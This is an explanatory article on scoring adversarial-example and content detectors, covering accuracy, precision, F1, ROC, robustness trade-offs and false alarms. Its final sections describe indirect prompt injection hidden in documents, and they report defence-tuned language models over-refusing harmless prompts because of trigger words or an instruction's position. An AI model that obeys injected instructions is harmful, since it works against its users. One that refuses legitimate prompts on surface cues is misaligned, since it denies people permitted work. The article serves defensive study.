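# Judging adversarially trained detectors: reading accuracy, precision and F1 when detections and false alarms both rise

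## What a detector decides and what each score counts

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or crafted so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy and defined terms for adversarial machine learning, the field that covers these attacks and the defences against them. Some defences retrain the model under attack, while others put a detector in front of it. Researchers judge both mainly by accuracy, precision and F1, which respond differently when a detector catches more attacks and also raises more false alarms.

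In the usual image example, an attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and shifts each pixel slightly, choosing the shifts so that the label changes but the picture looks the same to a person. *RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020) defines an adversarial image in roughly this way. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) says the shift is commonly at most 2 or 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

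Text attacks can be much cruder. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes several ways that people who post abuse evade filters, including misspelling slurs on purpose so that a filter trained on the normal spelling misses the message.

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels, usually alongside clean inputs, which no attacker has altered. The altered photograph is labeled with its true class, and the misspelled slur is labeled as abuse. *ContiGuard* (2026) disguised texts from Jigsaw, a large English dataset for toxicity detection, in nine ways, with 2,584 training texts and 1,294 test texts for each disguise. It then fine-tuned a detector on one disguise and tested it on the others. Some methods also train the attacker. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) trains a detector of machine-written text together with an attacker that tries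 to evade it.

The model that undergoes adversarial training is not always the one that raises the alarm, so "we used adversarial training" leaves open which component changed. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, was adversarially trained while its detector stayed the same. The detector still offered a better trade-off between detections and false alarms. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) treats adversarial training and a separate detector as alternative defences. It finds the detector stronger and warns that adversarial training can make a model worse on clean data.

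### Two jobs that share a name

Papers use the word "detection" for two different tasks. A content detector decides whether an input is harmful, fake or malicious, even if someone has disguised it. A tamper detector decides whether someone has altered an input to fool a model, regardless of its content.

Kim and colleagues built a content detector and a tamper detector in one paper. The content detector, built for a competition, had to tell deepfakes from real photographs. The tamper detector, built in a separate investigation, smooths the image slightly, runs an existing deepfake detector on the original and smoothed versions, and treats a large change in that detector's output as a sign of tampering.

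A content detector and a tamper detector should give opposite results on some inputs. Given a deepfake without adversarial noise, only the content detector should flag it. If someone adds adversarial noise to a genuine photograph, the tamper detector should flag it and the content detector should not.

A false alarm therefore means something different in each job. For the content detector, it is a real photograph called fake or a harmless request blocked by a filter. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measures such blocking in filters that guard language models against prompt injection (text written to hijack the model's instructions), and reports that they flag benign prompts merely for containing security-related wording. For the tamper detector, a false alarm is an unaltered input called altered. The underlying classifier might have labelled that input correctly. The input may also be a deepfake, in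 which case stopping it harms no one but still counts as an error.

A benign input is one whose correct answer is "do not flag". For a tamper detector, benign and clean inputs are the same thing, and much of the image literature uses the words interchangeably. For a content detector, they differ. An untouched abusive post is clean, but the detector should flag it, and a friendly post full of deliberate misspellings is benign even though it isn't clean.

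### The four counts and the scores

Whichever job the detector does, each test input lands in one of four boxes.

- True positive (TP): the detector flags an input that it should flag.
- False negative (FN): the detector passes an input that it should flag. This is a miss.
- False positive (FP): the detector flags a benign input. This is a false alarm.
- True negative (TN): the detector passes a benign input.

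The scores are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), also known as recall or the true positive rate
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), also known as the false positive rate
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 adversarial inputs, which the detector should flag, and 1,000 benign ones. Before adversarial training, the detector catches 60% of the adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 2% of the benign ones. Afterwards, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 8%.

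| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 600 | 900 |
| FN | 400 | 100 |
| FP | 20 | 80 |
| TN | 980 | 920 |
| Detection rate | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| F1 | 0.741 | 0.909 |

The detector improved a lot by accuracy and F1 but got worse by precision.

On an evenly split test, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign inputs that pass. Training raised the detection rate by 30 points and lowered the benign pass rate by 6, and half of the 24-point difference is the 12-point gain in accuracy. Precision depends only on the ratio of false alarms to catches. The untrained detector raised one false alarm for every 30 attacks it caught; the trained one raises one for about every 11. F1 rises because the detector traded 300 misses for 60 extra false alarms, and the formula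 charges the same price for each. (Accuracy, precision and F1 would all come out differently if attacks made up some other share of the test.)

F1 ignores true negatives, so it can diverge from accuracy. *Fight Poison with Poison* reports that PECOLA, a rival detector, scored 50.24% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.96% in a setting with very few training examples. These scores fit a detector that passes nearly everything as human-written on a roughly even test, getting the human-written half right but catching almost no machine-written text. A detector that flagged everything as machine-written would also score 50% accuracy on an even test, but its F1 would be 66.7%.

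F1 exceeds accuracy exactly when true positives outnumber true negatives. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, this means the detector makes more false alarms than misses. A reader who has only those two scores can therefore tell which kind of error is more common.

Precision does not count missed attacks. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) tested detectors on 1,800 adversarial and 1,800 benign recordings of spoken commands. The most precise single method filtered out the highest and lowest frequencies and checked whether the speech model changed its answer. Its precision was 97.3%, but it caught only 40.6% of the attacks.

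Two further scores belong to classifiers that sort inputs into classes and raise no alarm. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a specified attack:

- Clean accuracy = correctly labelled clean inputs / all clean inputs
- Robust accuracy = correctly labelled attacked inputs / all attacked inputs

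A robust accuracy figure is close to meaningless without the attack and its limit next to it. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) attacked one ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that improves a perturbation step by step. Robust accuracy was 39.97% when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited to 0.1, 6.21% at 0.2 and 0.74% at 0.3, and it had reached zero by 0.6.

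### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Yun and colleagues' detector, for instance, scores how unevenly an image's internal representation changes from one layer of the classifier to the next. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign inputs. Each threshold gives one pair of detection rate and false-alarm rate, and the table above gives each detector's counts at a single threshold.

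Rajaratnam and colleagues' voting detector alters each recording in six ways and counts one vote for "adversarial" each time an alteration changes the speech model's answer. When the detector needs at least three votes to flag a recording, it has 96.1% precision and an 88.1% detection rate. When it needs only two, precision falls to 93.5% and the detection rate rises to 91.2%.

The paper gives no false-alarm rates, but on an evenly split test they follow from the other two numbers:

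False-alarm rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision

The false-alarm rate works out at about 3.6% with three votes and 6.3% with two, an increase of roughly three quarters, while F1 barely changes, from 0.919 to 0.924. Detections and false alarms both rose, as in the worked example, even though nobody retrained anything here. Another of the paper's methods, which scores how far the model's output moves, has a worse false-alarm rate. It catches 92.4% of attacks at 76.9% precision, so by the same formula its false-alarm rate must be near 28%.

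The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve, written AUC or AUROC. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 100% is perfect separation and 50% is equivalent to guessing. The AUC can also fall far below 50%. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), removing a training component called adaptive training cut the AUC under PGD from 81.66% to 0.98%, which means the detector nearly always scored attacked images lower than clean ones.

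An AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all benign inputs. Some papers therefore report single points on the ROC curve. *NeuroTrace* (2026) gives the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate and the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate.

### One set of outputs, several sets of numbers

The formulas above are standard, but there is no standard way to sort cases into true and false positives and negatives, especially when a tamper detector protects a classifier and an attack may fail without the detector's help.

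Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, present a detector that classifies an image by two different distance measures and flags it when the two results disagree. They count an attacked image as a true positive if the detector flags it or the system still assigns the right class, and as a false negative only if it passes unflagged with a wrong label. They count a clean image as a false positive if the detector flags it or the system mislabels it. These counts therefore measure whether the whole system handled each image correctly, so recall in their table is the share of attacked images that were either flagged or classified correctly, not just the share flagged.

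The strongest version of the detector has a recall of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a limit of 2/255, but another table in the same paper gives it a detection rate of 71.26% under the same attack and limit. The detection rate counts only flagged images, and only among those that the detector had recognised as clean before the attack. Much of the gap presumably comes from attacked images that the detector did not flag but the system still labelled correctly.

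Before testing, Eniser and colleagues discard every original image that the classifier gets wrong and every attacked image that it gets right. This leaves correctly classified originals and successful attacks on them. That is a reasonable test of the detector alone, but it excludes harder cases that the whole system has to handle in use.

Other papers report a joint score for detector and classifier. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, define "end-to-end accuracy" by adding the clean inputs that the system passes and labels correctly to the adversarial inputs that it blocks. An attacked image that slips past the detector and still gets the right label earns nothing under that definition. Yun and colleagues do give credit for it. They then weight the two groups by p, the share of inputs that are adversarial:

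Overall system accuracy = (1 − p) × system clean accuracy + p × system robust accuracy

With p at one half, this is the same quantity that Li and Shoukry call accuracy.

The untrained detector from the worked example shows how the same outputs score under each convention. Suppose it checks images for tampering before they reach an image classifier. The classifier correctly labels 150 of the 400 attacks the detector misses, and mislabels 50 of the 980 clean images the detector passes. It would have mislabeled all 600 attacks the detector catches, and correctly labeled the 20 clean images the detector wrongly flags.

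| Counting rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags alone | 60.0% | 2.0% | 79.0% |
| Li and Shoukry: correct labels count as successes | 75.0% | 7.0% | 84.0% |
| Eniser and colleagues: failed attacks and mislabelled originals removed | 70.6% | 2.1% | 85.0% |
| Kaul and colleagues: end-to-end accuracy | 60.0% | 2.0% | 76.5% |

The detector is the same in all these rows, but its accuracy ranges from 76.5% to 85.0%. That difference is as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

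A joint score also doesn't show how much the detector and the classifier each contributed. When Yun and colleagues attacked their detector and an ordinary classifier together, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, the system's robust accuracy was between 20.7% and 23.4%. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the same detector, it was about 93%. The score also depends heavily on the threshold. Under another attack aimed at both parts, robust accuracy was 33.7% at a 5% false-alarm rate and 80.8% at a 50% rate, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Reports of system robust accuracy should therefore include system clean accuracy.

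A detector's score under attack is not directly comparable with the robust accuracy of a classifier that has no detector, because refusing to answer is easier than answering correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows that a detector that withstands perturbations of a given size can be converted into a classifier that withstands perturbations of half that size, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. This casts doubt on some published results. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly missed at most 19% of attacks of size 4, at a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. That would imply a classifier much more robust at size 2 than the best one known at the time, which had a robust accuracy of only 10%.

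### Before comparing two tables

Papers use "accuracy" for different measures. Kaul and colleagues' "binary detection accuracy" covers both clean and adversarial inputs, while "detection accuracy" in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) is a detection rate, the share of adversarial examples detected. That rate fell to 50.67% when an attacker optimised against the detector and recovered to 95.74% after five rounds of training on such attacks. Because the score includes no benign inputs, a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. A detector can therefore score well on fakes and still raise many false alarms. Kim and colleagues' deepfake detector reached 99.4% accuracy on the baseline deepfakes, but its final competition score was 0.6986, which they attribute to a high false-positive rate on real images.

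After that, a reader should establish:

- whether the detector looks for harmful content or for tampering, since this decides which inputs count as benign;
- how many adversarial and benign inputs the test holds, and whether anyone removed failed attacks or misclassified originals;
- whether a correct label from the classifier can turn a miss into a success;
- which attack the testers used, with what limit, and whether it targeted the detector as well as the classifier;
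- what threshold, or what false-alarm rate, the numbers belong to.

Redoing the sums is worthwhile when a paper prints the four counts, or enough to rebuild them. Li and Shoukry print the counts for the basic version of their detector on CIFAR-10. Under the weaker attack, 4,035 true positives, 965 false negatives, 260 false positives and 4,740 true negatives give the published precision of 0.94, recall of 0.81 and F1 of 0.87. The scores for the strongest version on Tiny-ImageNet, their harder dataset, are inconsistent. The table gives a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.87, but F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.79. The abstract gives the recall as 0.94, which would raise F1 only to 0.81.

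## Why adversarial training can cause errors on ordinary inputs

The worked example above assumed that adversarial training raised a detector's false-alarm rate from 2% to 8%. Most research on why adversarial training causes such errors concerns image classifiers, which tend to become less accurate on unaltered images as they become more accurate on adversarial ones. Content detectors have an extra problem. Attackers usually disguise only harmful inputs, so the disguised examples in the training data are usually harmful too.

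### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, so that its average loss over the training inputs is small. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output for an input x moves away from the correct label y. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

Minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ(x + δ) is the model's output on the altered input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by at most 8/255. In each training step, an attack such as PGD searches for the δ in Δ that most increases the current model's loss, and the trainer then updates θ to reduce the loss on that altered input.

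The objective keeps the label y fixed for every allowed change δ, which is right only if none of those changes alters the correct answer. It also uses only the worst-case loss, so a model that classifies x correctly is still penalized if it misclassifies some nearby x + δ. Trainers often mix in clean inputs to reduce this effect. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues did so in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), but clean accuracy still fell on full-sized image datasets.

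### Features that predict well but break easily

Tsipras and colleagues explain the fall with an artificial dataset in which they can prove it. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is a random draw from a bell curve with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is tiny.

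With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, which fits the paper's conditions, the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the mean 0.03, or three standard deviations, on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average is therefore right 99.9% of the time. A model trained for clean accuracy will rely on the average because it is more accurate than the feature that matches the label 95% of the time.

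An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely changes the first feature, which is either +1 or −1, so a model that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Adversarial training pushes a model towards using only that feature, which lowers its clean accuracy by about five percentage points.

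No combination of features avoids this tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy on this dataset is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate, a limit of 19 times that rate when p is 95%. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart. After the attack, a typical positive input has a first feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. A clean negative input whose first feature is wrong looks the same, so the classifier must treat the two alike. Such positives make up 95% of attacked positives, and such negatives make up 5% of clean negatives, so the classifier gains at most 19 correct answers under attack for each error it makes on clean inputs.

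More training data would not help here, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself. The dataset was designed so that no feature is both robust and nearly perfectly predictive. If p were 100%, the trade-off would vanish. The theorem therefore shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not whether photographs or emails resemble this toy dataset.

There is some evidence that real data can show the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as the toy model. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that a standard linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while an adversarially trained one dropped them. They also got a robust classifier by ordinary training on only the more predictive pixels. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the toy model predicts. According to the summary in *Sparse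 Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), Ilyas and colleagues likewise blame features that help with clean classification but that small perturbations can disrupt.

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on ordinary inputs when there are few training examples, because the altered copies act as extra data. This gain was clearest on MNIST. It shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy.

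### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

Robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change could push across the decision boundary.

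Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, give figures that fit into this sum. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The standard model had 4.9% natural error and 95.1% boundary error, so the attack beat it every time. After adversarial training at the same limit, natural error was 15.9% and boundary error 41.0%. Training removed 54 points of boundary error and added 11 points of natural error. (A stronger attack might find more boundary error than PGD did.)

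The training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

Minimise: average of [ φ(f(x)·y) + maximum over x′ near x of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

For a two-class problem, f(x) is a score whose sign gives the predicted class, and φ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term rewards correct labels on clean inputs. The second term, which doesn't use the true label, penalises a model whose prediction changes between x and a nearby x′. A larger λ favours clean accuracy over robustness.

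TRADES was a clear advance when it appeared, reaching about 57% robust accuracy against attackers with full access to the model, compared with at most about 47% for earlier defences. Hou and Liu cite later work by Gowal and colleagues (2020), in which plain adversarial training reached comparable trade-offs once its perturbation limit was adjusted. This suggests that λ and the perturbation limit both adjust the same trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness.

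The sum holds for any classifier, so it does not by itself prove that reducing one error must raise the other. Zhang and colleagues show this with another artificial dataset. Its inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, in strips of width ε labelled alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no natural errors, but an attacker who can move an input by ε can always push it into a neighbouring strip, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong on half of them, attacked or not, and 50% is the lowest robust error possible on this dataset. If "positive" means "flag", a detector that flags everything achieves this lowest robust error.

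### Changes that do alter the correct label

When the attacker moves an input from a negative strip into a positive one, "positive" becomes the correct answer for the new point. The accurate classifier gives that answer, but it still counts as a robust error because robust error is defined by the original input's label.

Zhang and colleagues' example works as a small case of excessive invariance, though they do not present it that way. A model with this fault, which Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2020, ignores changes that alter the correct label.

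The same fault can easily occur in a text filter. Suppose a trainer wants a threat detector to catch misspellings and lets the simulated attacker change any one letter. "I'm going to kill him" is a threat, so every one-letter variant keeps the label "threat" during training, including "I'm going to bill him". The detector therefore learns to flag ordinary messages about billing. The fault lies in allowing a change that should have changed the label, not in the optimisation.

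Errors from excessive invariance need a different remedy from errors caused by fragile features. When fragile features are the cause, the model has given up real information in exchange for robustness. Excessive invariance instead means that the set Δ is too large or badly chosen, so a narrower set that leaves out label-changing edits should remove those errors without reducing genuine robustness.

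### How much clean accuracy image classifiers lose

The cleanest measurements come from varying only the perturbation limit while keeping the network and training recipe fixed. Hou and Liu did this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Limit in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked at 2/255 | CIFAR-10, attacked at 8/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked at 8/255 |
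|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 69.8 | 5.1 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 28.7 | 66.1 | 10.8 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 78.6 | 36.6 | 61.1 | 15.9 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 75.8 | 43.1 | 55.6 | 20.1 |

Clean accuracy falls with each increase in the training perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the first increase lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy against the 2/255 attack by 68 points. Training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 20 on CIFAR-100. It also does slightly worse against the 2/255 attack than training at 2/255 does, so preparing for a stronger attacker than the real one reduces accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

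In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looks for the same loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs across the published literature. The July 2026 benchmark covers 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. The papers behind these models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of an ordinary model of the same design. Bunzel looked up that number for 184 of the robust models and computed the gap between each one and its ordinary counterpart.

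For 94 of the 184, however, no one had published a standard accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related architecture as a proxy. The table gives the mean shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points, with and without the proxies.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
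| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The headline range of 3.5 to 17.5 points narrows to 4.0 to 14.0 with exact matches. No robust model outperformed its match by more than 0.4 points.

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 is especially doubtful. Bunzel places the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is the paper's figure for the same proxy architecture on CIFAR-10. The paper's main CIFAR-100 references are 80.75% and 72.92%. The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to have used a CIFAR-10 number, which would also affect any other model with that proxy. A large gap on CIFAR-100 is still plausible, given Hou and Liu's loss of nearly 20 points, but the ten exact matches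 are the better evidence from *VanillaBench*.

Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables, which are the better source. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.5%.

Even the exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the robust and standard models came from different research groups with different recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data. The newest robust model dates from 2024, so the benchmark shows only what the field had achieved by then. The lost points of clean accuracy also don't translate directly into false alarms, because they measure mislabeled photographs in a ten-class classifier, while a detector's errors on clean inputs can be either misses or false alarms.

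### The case that the trade-off is avoidable

Accuracy and robustness need not conflict if the classes are well separated. Suppose any two images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, and the attacker can move an image by at most ε. A moved image is then still closer to its original than to any original image of another class, so a rule that gives every input the label of the nearest original would classify all the clean and attacked images correctly. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) is the usual reference for this argument.

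Both artificial datasets above violate that premise, since the bell curves of the two classes overlap in the one from Tsipras and colleagues, and the strips touch in the one from Zhang and colleagues. Photographs seem more likely to satisfy it. If a photograph of a cat and one of a truck were within 2ε of each other, the image halfway between them would be an allowed attack on both, which is hard to imagine when an attack can shift brightness by only a few steps. The premise is much less likely to hold for text, where changing one letter turns "kill" into "bill".

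Separation guarantees that a perfect rule exists but doesn't provide a way to find one, because the nearest-original rule needs the correctly labelled originals of images the model has never seen. Even if the argument is right, networks trained on 50,000 photographs may still lose clean accuracy. The cause would then be too little data or poor training methods, both of which can be improved.

The best-known attempt at improvement is to add unlabelled data, which Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), among others, have argued for. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that in a simple case with two bell-shaped classes in d dimensions, the gap between the lower bounds on standard and robust error grows with d, and a number of unlabelled points proportional to √d can close it. The theorem requires fresh data, but researchers usually compare methods on a fixed training set,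 so they tend to use altered copies of the labelled images instead, which contain less new information.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that part of the usual loss in clean accuracy brings little gain in robustness. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and identified the borderline images, which an attacker could get misclassified with a tenth of that perturbation. Weakening the training attack on only those images improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness, while weakening it on the remaining images sharply reduced robustness.

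In Bunzel's yearly averages for the leaderboard, the clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 87.1% for 2018 models to 91.4% for 2024 models, with a dip in between. Both averages are still below the accuracy of the best standard models.

Recent methods narrow the gap further, but their reported accuracies need careful reading. Hou and Liu report that their own network reached 93.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.2% under the 8/255 attack, both higher than the fixed-limit ResNet-18 at 8/255. But the network takes the expected attack strength as an input, so the two figures come from different settings, and the user must choose one before knowing whether an attack is under way. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the larger version of the network also scored only 21.8%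 under the 8/255 attack, against 39.6% for a model trained only for that attack.

Wang, Ding and Wang take a large pretrained image model and adversarially train only about 5% of its parameters, those that respond most strongly to attacks. On CIFAR-10, this method was more accurate than LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large models efficiently, by 3.0 points on clean images and 2.8 points under a PGD attack. Both methods used adversarial training, so clean accuracy could still be substantially lower than an ordinary model's.

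The theorems on the two sides do not contradict each other, because they describe different kinds of data. The experiments suggest that current adversarial training methods do reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, but that this reduction has been shrinking for years, at least on image benchmarks.

### When attackers disguise only harmful inputs

All of this assumes an attacker who alters inputs of every class. A content detector usually faces a lopsided version of the problem. Someone sending malware has a reason to disguise it, while someone sending a holiday photograph does not. A trainer who copies this pattern attacks only the harmful half of the training set:

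Minimise: average over benign x of L(f_θ(x), "pass") + average over harmful x of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), "flag") ]

The second term extends the flagged region outwards from every harmful example, as far as the attacker can reach. Only benign training examples limit this extension, and only in the areas where they lie. Suppose a detector gives each message a score and flags anything above 8. The benign training messages score between 0 and 6, and the harmful ones start at 10. If a disguise can lower a harmful message's score by 3, adversarial training has to lower the threshold to 7. The benign training messages all still pass, so the developer sees no new false alarms. But a benign message that scores 7.5, of a kind missing from the training set, used to pass and is now flagged. If a disguise can lower the score by 5, the threshold has to fall to 5, and the detector flags even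 familiar benign messages that score between 5 and 6.

If every disguised example in the training set is harmful, disguise predicts harm perfectly in that set, and the detector can reduce its loss by looking for disguise alone. This is correct for a tamper detector, but a content detector that learns to do this will also flag harmless messages that contain misspellings, compressed files or odd formatting. A benign test set of tidy, unaltered text won't reveal these false alarms.

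### False alarms in prompt-injection detectors

The most direct evidence comes from filters for language models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document that a model will read while working for someone else. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examine how well detectors can be trained to spot such documents. They built training sets from documents in two question-answering collections, SQuAD and TriviaQA, inserting an instruction into 60% of the documents and leaving the rest clean. This is plain supervised training on one simple attack, without a search for the worst case.

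They then measured false alarms on 900 clean documents from each collection.

| Detector model | Trained on SQuAD, tested on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD, tested on TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.0% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.0% | 11.1% | 0.1% | 6.1% |

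The detectors almost never raised a false alarm on documents from the collection they were trained on, but on the other collection, five of the six false-alarm rates were between 6% and 27%. Detection transferred much better, with the SQuAD-trained DeBERTa catching at least 92% of the attacked TriviaQA documents for every attack type and position. A developer who tested only on held-out SQuAD documents would have concluded that this detector had no false-alarm problem.

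Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the model and the fluency of the documents. Their sample documents suggest a more specific reason. The SQuAD passages are encyclopedia prose, while the TriviaQA ones are scraped web pages with phrases such as "Keep typing to refine search" and "Book your room". A detector that has seen commands only in attacked documents could easily mistake these phrases for injected instructions. But training can't be the whole explanation, because Llama3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model given the same task without this training, wrongly flagged 76.1% of the clean TriviaQA documents and 2.6% of the SQuAD ones.

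One possible remedy is to put fewer attacked documents in the training set. The researchers tried this with SQuAD-trained detectors on TriviaQA. False alarms generally fell, but the worst-case detection rate fell by more. For Qwen2-0.5B, cutting the attacked share from 20% to 10% raised the false-alarm rate. Every version flagged a document whenever "attack" scored higher than "clean", so part of the effect of training on fewer attacks may resemble that of raising the threshold, which makes a detector less likely to flag any document. Comparing the versions at the same false-alarm rate would show whether any mixture produced a better detector.

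### Refusals that depend on surface words and position

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut more directly in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They ran five prompt filters on 113 benign prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, and on the same prompts without those words.

| Filter | Flagged with the trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
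| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The prompts are harmless either way, so any drop in false alarms is due to the words. For ProtectAIv2 the drop is 30 percentage points, or about 34 prompts. PromptGuard2 flags few prompts to begin with, but nearly all of its false alarms disappear. Deepset's drop is one prompt. Deepset and FMOPS also flagged about 65% of ordinary safe prompts in a separate test, so individual words are not their main problem.

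These figures are smaller than the one in the paper's abstract, which says that inserting one trigger word increases false refusals by up to 50%. That number appears to come from LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary safe prompts and 58.5% of the trigger prompts. These two sets of prompts differ by more than one inserted word.

The effect of training can't be measured in filters already on the market, because there is no untrained version to compare them with. Li and colleagues also tested language models before and after two kinds of defensive fine-tuning, StruQ and SecAlign, which teach a model to resist injected instructions. Llama-3 refused 7.1% of the trigger prompts before fine-tuning, 12.4% after StruQ and 15.9% after SecAlign. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 15.0% after StruQ but fell to zero after SecAlign. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to react to words,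 but it doesn't always. The samples are small, and the rise for Llama-3 after SecAlign amounts to ten prompts.

The position of an instruction had a much larger effect. Injected instructions in the training data typically come after the legitimate ones, so a model can learn to treat whatever comes later as an injection. The researchers put two harmless exam questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, into one prompt. Llama-3 fine-tuned with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 0.5% and 4%.

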